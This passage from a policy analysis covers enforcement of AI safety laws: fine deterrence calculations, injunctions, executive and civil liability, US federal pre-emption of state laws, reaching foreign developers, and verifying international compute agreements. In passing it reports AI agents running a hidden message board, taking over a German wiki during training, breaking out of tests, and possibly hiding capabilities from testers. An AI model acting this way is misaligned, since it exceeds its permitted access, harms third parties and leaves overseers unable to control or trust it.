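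At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive practices. The Washington Post reported in July 2023 that the FTC had demanded records from OpenAI about its data security and about false statements its models had made about people. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of this ban. It can put the company under an order, often through a settlement, and seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. An FTC inquiry is therefore most useful for obtaining evidence and imposing new duties.

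### When a fine deters

The maximum fines that apply to developers differ enormously.

| Law | Maximum fine | How the authority imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission decides, subject to court review |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | The Attorney General sues |
| RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The Attorney General sues |
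| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | The Attorney General or certain local prosecutors sue |
| Florida's law on deceptive practices | $10,000 per violation | The Attorney General sues |

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the company has to pay, F is the size of the fine and G is the company's gain from breaking the rule.

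Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $128,000 a minute, according to its securities filing. At that rate, the company would take in an amount equal to SB 53's maximum fine for one violation in just under eight minutes. Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, and 3% of that is about $2 billion.

This comparison uses revenue, although Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter. It also assumes a single maximum fine, whereas authorities seldom impose the maximum and a company may commit several violations. Most importantly, the EU's limit depends on turnover in the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. Four quarters at that level would total $5.6 billion, so the limit for a fine decided in 2026 would be roughly $170 million, about a twelfth of the first estimate. Because Anthropic is growing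 so fast, a fine decided a year later could be much larger.

Suppose a developer of this size skips a required test to release a model a month early and gains $300 million (an invented figure). One fine under SB 53 would not deter it, even if the state were certain to win. An EU fine of $2 billion would deter it only if the chance of having to pay it were above 15%. If officials have a 50% chance of discovering the breach, a 50% chance of then bringing a case, and a 50% chance of winning it, the chance of a fine is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. The expected fine is then $250 million, less than the gain. If the fine were capped at $170 million, the developer would still profit even if it were certain to pay.

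In this formula, doubling p, the chance that the fine is paid, deters as much as doubling the fine. More staff at the AI Office could raise p without a change in the law, which strengthens the case for hiring them. Incident reports and protection for employees also raise p.

Many breaches are not calculated, however. The OpenAI leaders who did not know about the agents' message board, for example, could not have weighed the risk of a fine. In such cases, a fine works indirectly by making a company spend more on finding out what its models and staff are doing. That is a reason to punish careless breaches as well as deliberate ones.

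### Orders, executives, lawsuits and contracts

An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, works no matter how rich the company is. If the company disobeys, a judge can impose further penalties and in some cases jail the people responsible. According to Headwaters Wire, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October. Under an injunction, the judge would have decided when training could resume. The EU's power to restrict or recall a model has a similar effect, and the Commission can use it without going to court first.

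The difficulty is writing an order specific enough to enforce. An order to "use proper safeguards" would lead to the same disputes as a vague safety framework. A judge could more easily enforce an order to suspend hacking tests until an outside inspector confirms that the test environment is isolated.

Another weakness of fines is that shareholders pay for decisions that executives make. Personal liability addresses this by penalizing the executives themselves. After the Enron scandal, the United States required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, with up to 20 years in prison for willfully certifying false ones. A similar rule for AI could make an executive sign a statement that the company had completed its required safety tests. The liable person should have the authority to stop a release. Otherwise, a company could shift the blame to a safety officer with little power.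 Executives might also avoid asking for bad news, so the rule would have to cover deliberate ignorance.

Civil liability lets injured people and companies claim compensation without waiting for a regulator. Unlike a fixed fine, compensation grows with the damage. But a victim has to trace the harm to a model and usually also show that the developer was careless, which is difficult when the developer holds the evidence. If a terrorist uses advice from a model, the developer will also blame the terrorist. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. From 9 December 2026, EU rules on defective products apply strict liability to software that harms individuals, although the claimant still has to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

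Exclusion from public contracts can hurt a developer with large government sales and costs a regulator little to enforce. US agencies normally limit such bans to about three years. The threat is weak against a company that sells mostly to consumers, and it is less credible if an agency has only two or three suitable suppliers. An agency can instead withhold payment until the developer repairs a fault, and is more likely to do that than to end the contract.

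### Harms too large for a company to pay for

Fines and lawsuits give a company too little reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it. Suppose a release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion in damage, and the developer could pay at most $100 billion. The expected damage is $2 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $100 million. A $500 million safeguard that removed the risk would be worth its cost to society but not to the developer.

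Compulsory insurance can make more money available to victims. An insurer can also inspect a developer before offering cover and charge more if its safeguards are poor. None of the laws in the table of fines requires such insurance, and insurers can cover only limited losses. According to the non-profits' complaint, Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

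American nuclear law partly solves this problem by pooling the risk. Each large reactor must have about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to around $16 billion. AI developers in such a pool would have a reason to watch each other's safety, since each would pay for the others' accidents. But the scheme also caps what operators owe. Even $16 billion is less than 1% of the damage in the example, and the state or the victims would bear the rest.

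The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. Developers would then pay for that risk before a catastrophe happens, in amounts they could afford, so the damages would still influence their decisions. A court might consider such damages in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, but judges would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen. The approach also fails if the first serious incident is itself the catastrophe.

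For harms on this scale, the most suitable consequences are those that apply when a developer breaks a safety rule, before anyone is hurt. A regulator or judge can stop a training run, suspend internal use or withdraw a model while the company is still solvent and the damage can still be avoided. Holding executives personally liable for deliberately ignoring such an order would also suit these cases, because they can lose their jobs or go to prison even if the company could pay for little of the damage. Insurance and civil claims are better suited to smaller accidents, where the company survives and can compensate the victims.

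## Conflicts between jurisdictions and the position of government projects

A regulator or judge can stop a training run only if the law gives them power over the developer. A company can train a model in Texas, test it in London and sell it in Seoul, and each government may set different requirements or none. In the United States, the federal government is also trying to remove existing state rules.

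### Federal pre-emption

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called pre-emption. Congress can specify which state laws a statute overrides, and courts can also find conflicts that Congress did not mention. A president cannot override a state law by executive order alone. The law firm ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) points out that state AI laws therefore stay enforceable until a court or Congress acts.

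President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 put pressure on the states instead. The text, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sets out these steps:

- The Justice Department creates a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state laws.
- States on the list lose federal broadband money that is not needed to build networks. Agencies consider making other grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its law.
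- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
- The Federal Trade Commission explains when a state law that makes models alter "truthful outputs" conflicts with the federal ban on deception.
- White House advisers draft a law for Congress that overrides state AI laws but spares some subjects, including child safety.

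Only the Justice Department met its deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favours free markets. The department set up the task force on 9 January. The Commerce Department's list was due on 11 March but had not appeared when the law firm Jenner & Block wrote *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that spring. The delay mattered because the loss of broadband money and the communications commission's proceeding both depend on the list.

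The department's first target was a Colorado law that would require developers and users of AI to prevent discrimination by algorithms. The developer xAI sued on 9 April 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April and argued that the law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by compelling discrimination by race and sex. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court decides whether to block it temporarily, according to Jenner & Block.

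That argument would not work against California's SB 53, which has nothing to do with race or sex, but two other arguments in the executive order might. The first is that some state laws violate free speech by compelling disclosure. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handle hate speech and other contested content. But a summary of safety tests is closer to an ordinary product disclosure than to an opinion on hate speech. The second is that states are regulating beyond their borders. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on pork from tightly confined pigs even though most of the farms were in other states.

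Congress could settle the matter but has failed several times. In 2025 some Republicans proposed a moratorium that would have overridden state laws aimed specifically at AI and replaced them with what LawAI, a legal research institute, called "essentially nothing". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. An attempt to put pre-emption into that year's defence bill also failed, according to MultiState (2025).

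In June 2026 a House draft by Obernolte and Trahan, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), offered the states more in return. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have created federal duties for frontier developers and, for three years, blocked state laws on developing AI but not on using it. LawAI opposed the draft as written but supported a version with narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers. The sponsors moved in that direction a few weeks later with the FRONTIER Act. In reactions collected by Capitol Releases, a policy director at the audit institute AVERI praised its narrower pre-emption.

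The Senate draft that stalled in September would also have overridden state AI laws. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Senator John Kennedy thought an AI bill was impossible before the November elections and unlikely in the weeks after them. The Democrats then won both chambers. As of early December 2026, no federal statute had displaced SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act.

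States have continued to legislate on AI. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that lawmakers returned with narrower bills after governors rejected broader ones. Illinois passed a frontier AI bill shortly before the House draft appeared (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for federal safety rules that would not pre-empt state law and that they could enforce themselves, according to *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026). California sued OpenAI two months later. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argued that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's experiments.

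What happens to such cases would depend on the wording of any override. The 2025 moratorium would have left in place laws that apply to everyone, such as the unfair-competition and nuisance laws behind California's suit. A broader clause could bar any state claim about how a company develops AI, which might defeat the suit as well as SB 53.

### One national rule or a federal minimum

The White House argues that 50 sets of state rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. This is a fair complaint about laws like Colorado's, which apply to many small companies, but a weak one about SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which put most duties on large companies and share their main definitions. A developer can comply with both even where they differ, for example by meeting the shorter of their two deadlines for reporting incidents. It would face a true conflict only if one state required something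 that another prohibited.

Better arguments exist for a single national rule. Federal agencies have classified intelligence about foreign hackers and biological weapons, which a state office lacks. Developers also rarely build a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rule for people in other states, who never voted for its legislature.

Supporters of a federal minimum want Congress to set duties that states can add to. ARI and the other signatories of the September letter to the Senate warned against trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones. States can also act while Congress is deadlocked, and their attorneys general can bring cases that a federal agency with few staff or little interest would leave alone. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the states as "laboratories of democracy" trying different approaches. As states copy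 each other's laws more closely, there are fewer differences to learn from and fewer to comply with, which weakens both this argument for state laws and the standard argument against a patchwork of them.

American car regulation offers a compromise. Federal law has let California apply for permission to set stricter emission standards, which other states may copy, so manufacturers face two standards at most. But the arrangement depends on federal goodwill, and in 2025 Congress cancelled three of California's permissions.

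Timing matters more than the choice between these models. If a federal override takes effect as soon as Congress passes it, developers could have no binding duties for years while an agency writes the federal rules. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in place until an equivalent federal one is in force and an agency has the staff to enforce it.

### Reaching a developer abroad

Most governments have none of the leading developers on their territory, so their main source of power is control over access to customers in their country. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under Article 54, a developer from outside the EU must first appoint an authorised representative in the EU. The representative checks that the developer has prepared its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years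 and answers the AI Office's questions. If the developer breaches its duties, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office why. The representative gives officials someone to contact, but the developer's money and staff may still be out of reach.

Italy faced this problem in January 2025, when its data protection authority questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights.

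A country that hosts data centres can also regulate what happens inside them and cut off the power if the operator refuses to comply, while one that controls the supply of chips can attach conditions to their export. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, including some that foreign factories make with American technology. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration went further by setting security conditions for supplying large numbers of chips to data centres abroad. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. Such conditions work only while buyers have no good alternative, and each new restriction gives China more reason to develop its own chips.

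Developers can respond to a jurisdiction's rules by withholding products from its market. In 2024 Meta withheld Llama models that could process images from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after an order from the country's data protection authority, but restored it about four weeks later with new privacy notices and controls. The threat to leave is weaker against the EU, with about 450 million people, than against a small country, where a developer would lose fewer customers.

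Withholding a model from the EU would not fully protect the public there, because the model could still attack European computers from servers in the United States. OpenAI's agents, for example, took over a German wiki during training. People in the EU would also lose the use of the model, and the developer would escape the EU's duties for it, including incident reports, though general laws on hacking and data protection would still apply. Lawmakers could address this by basing duties on where a model causes harm, but collecting a fine from a company with no European business would remain difficult.

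### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act already covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. China's main rules for models like ChatGPT, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, apply to what companies offer to the public in mainland China.

| | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 22 January 2026 | 15 August 2023 |
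| Trigger | Training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP, with further criteria in a decree | A public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
| Main duties | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life; run a system for handling safety incidents; send the results to the science ministry | Complete a security assessment and file details of the algorithm with the authorities; keep banned content out |
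| Foreign companies | Large ones without a Korean office must appoint a representative | Authorities can have a service blocked |
| Consequence | An order to correct the breach, then a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for ignoring it | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws |
| Outside the rules | AI used only for defence or national security | Research and internal use that the public cannot reach |

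South Korea imposes duties similar to the EU's, but its maximum fine is about a fiftieth of SB 53's, and the ministry promised not to fine companies for at least a year while they adjusted. Orders to correct a breach therefore matter more than the fines.

China's rules come closer to prior permission than anything in force in the United States, since regulators review many services before the public can use them. But much of the review concerns political content, so a model that is good at hacking could pass. The rules also do not cover a dangerous model that stays inside the laboratory.

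The UK has no statute that imposes duties on developers of the largest models. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government promised to seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but the UK AI Security Institute still tests models only with the developers' agreement.

### Would binding rules hand the lead to a rival?

The executive order describes the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and concludes that its companies must be free of cumbersome regulation. To get from the race to that conclusion, four things have to be true:

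1. Binding rules slow the leading developers by a significant amount.
2. The rival is close enough for the delay to matter.
3. The rival will not slow down as well.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the harm the rules prevent.

Some rules would slow a developer much more than others. Publishing a safety framework takes a few people a few weeks, and even a moderately thorough audit would cost the largest companies a tiny share of revenue. Reviews before release could cause longer delays, but a developer can train its next model while it waits. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead and each of its models waits three months for approval. Customers get every model three months later, so the public lead shrinks to three months and stays there, however many models follow. If the rule instead stopped all training for three months per model, two models would use up the lead. Competition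 is therefore a strong argument against long pauses in training but a weak one against disclosure, security and audit requirements.

The American lead in AI is shrinking fast, according to the senators who questioned the June export order. If the lead is only a few months, even one delayed release could matter. But a small lead also makes theft more damaging, since a rival that copies the best American weights catches up at once. Security rules may slow research somewhat, but they protect the lead better than speed does if the weights would otherwise be stolen.

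China regulates its developers, although its rules target public content more than catastrophic risk. American chip controls also slow them. Neither the rules nor the chip controls show whether China would match an American pause if it saw a chance to overtake. The race argument is therefore sound on this point, unless the two countries reach an agreement that each can verify.

The last premise is the hardest to test. If advanced AI gives one country a lasting military advantage, even a small lead could justify a great deal of risk. But a lead is useful only if the leading country controls its models, and in 2026 models broke out of tests at several of the leading American companies. A country gains little over its rival by being first to build a system it cannot control, and an accident would harm both. How much risk a lead justifies depends on how likely such an accident is, which nobody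 can yet estimate well. This uncertainty is a reason to prefer rules that reduce the risk with little delay.

### Projects run by or for governments

A state that believes in such a race may also build models itself or pay a contractor to do it, and these projects often fall outside the rules. The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems that a ministry or private company sells or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. No EU regulator therefore oversees a model that a defence ministry trains for itself and never puts on the market. A company that sells the same model to an army and to the public still has to follow the Act, because the model's use is not exclusively military.

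New York's amended RAISE Act applies only to nongovernmental developers, and the US Constitution generally prevents states from regulating federal operations. Federal agencies follow internal rules. A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025 requires them to test AI that strongly affects people's rights or safety, but it exempts national security systems. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, calls for senior officials to review such weapons before development and again before use. Because it was written for weapons, it provides little guidance on securing the weights of a general-purpose model or isolating its tests. This gap could grow because the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, uses federal supercomputers to train models for science.

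Fines make little sense against an agency, since taxpayers would pay them. Three other forms of oversight could do part of a regulator's work.

An inspector general is an official inside a department who investigates it and reports to its head and Congress. Inspectors general can demand records and employ staff with security clearance, so they could check who has copied a model's weights or whether a test was isolated. They can recommend changes but not order them. The defence secretary can stop an inquiry on national security grounds but must then explain the decision to Congress. Their independence is also fragile. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, and a federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials.

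Congressional committees can hold secret hearings and, more importantly, withhold money until a department meets a condition, such as passing a security test. But members have little time and few technical staff, and they usually learn about a secret project from the agency that runs it.

A classified audit would supply the missing expertise. The US Congress set a precedent in 1988 when it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency whose experts inspect the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites and make safety recommendations. The energy secretary must publicly accept or reject each recommendation. A similar board for AI could employ cleared engineers, test models and publish the number of faults it found without describing them. The nuclear board has no power to stop a dangerous project, so someone else would need that power over AI projects. Congress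 could withhold money for a larger training run until the head of the agency running the project certifies in writing that the project meets the board's standards.

### What an international agreement would have to verify

Domestic oversight does not reassure a rival state. Two governments might both prefer slower development, but neither will slow down without a way to verify that the other has too. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme after joining it.

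An agreement to limit large training runs, or to require tests before them, would raise four practical questions.

| Question | Possible method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Has each country declared all its large stocks of chips? | Manufacturers' sales records, satellite images, electricity use, intelligence | Smuggled chips and small sites |
| Are the chips where their owners declared them to be? | Signals that measure each chip's distance from known servers | Chips need secure hardware that can answer |
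| Is a declared site training a model above the limit? | Records of chip activity, which inspectors sample and check | Developers fear for their secrets |
| Did the developer run the required tests on the model it uses? | Joint testing, and fingerprints of the weights | A model may hide what it can do |

Location checks rely on the limited speed of signals, which travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a nearby server sends a request to a chip in a data centre and receives the reply within two milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 200 kilometres away, so it could not be in another country 1,000 kilometres from the server.

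The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that the chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they are training, so that inspectors can check what the chips are doing. The developer keeps a record of the whole training run. Inspectors pick some chips at random, rather than examining every one, then repeat short stretches of the training and check whether the results match the fingerprints. If a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 1% of them for a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one chip used for that run.

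Sampling cannot find chips that nobody declared. Before the Gulf War of 1991, international inspectors concentrated on Iraq's declared nuclear sites and missed a secret weapons programme. Large AI projects are harder to hide because they need so much computing. At the speed assumed earlier for H100 chips, 1,000 of them would need more than six years to reach 10^26 operations. Inspectors could ignore very small sites at first, as long as cheaters could not link many of them together. But 10,000 chips could finish in under eight months and draw only around 14 megawatts, including cooling. A site that size is easy to hide among ordinary data centres, and better training methods will reduce the number of chips a cheater needs.

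States can already exchange sales records and photograph large sites. Reliable activity records, however, would need chips that both sides trust, and the country that designs the chips could tamper with them. A first agreement might therefore cover incident reports and declarations of large data centres, with limits on training added later.

Political proposals have so far covered verification in less depth. The EU renewed its push for a global AI pact after the US elections and is raising the issue in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expected it to take time. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board, which the civil society groups behind November's open letter asked EU leaders to support. If it resembled the similarly named Financial Stability Board, it could coordinate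 national regulators and publish warnings but could not bind a country. The 26 US attorneys general also want cooperation to set the pace of development and prevent harmful superintelligence.

Any agreement also needs a consequence for cheating. Nuclear inspectors can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China can each veto action there. Each side's main sanction would be to resume its own AI training, so inspectors would have to detect a forbidden training run early enough for the other side to catch up.
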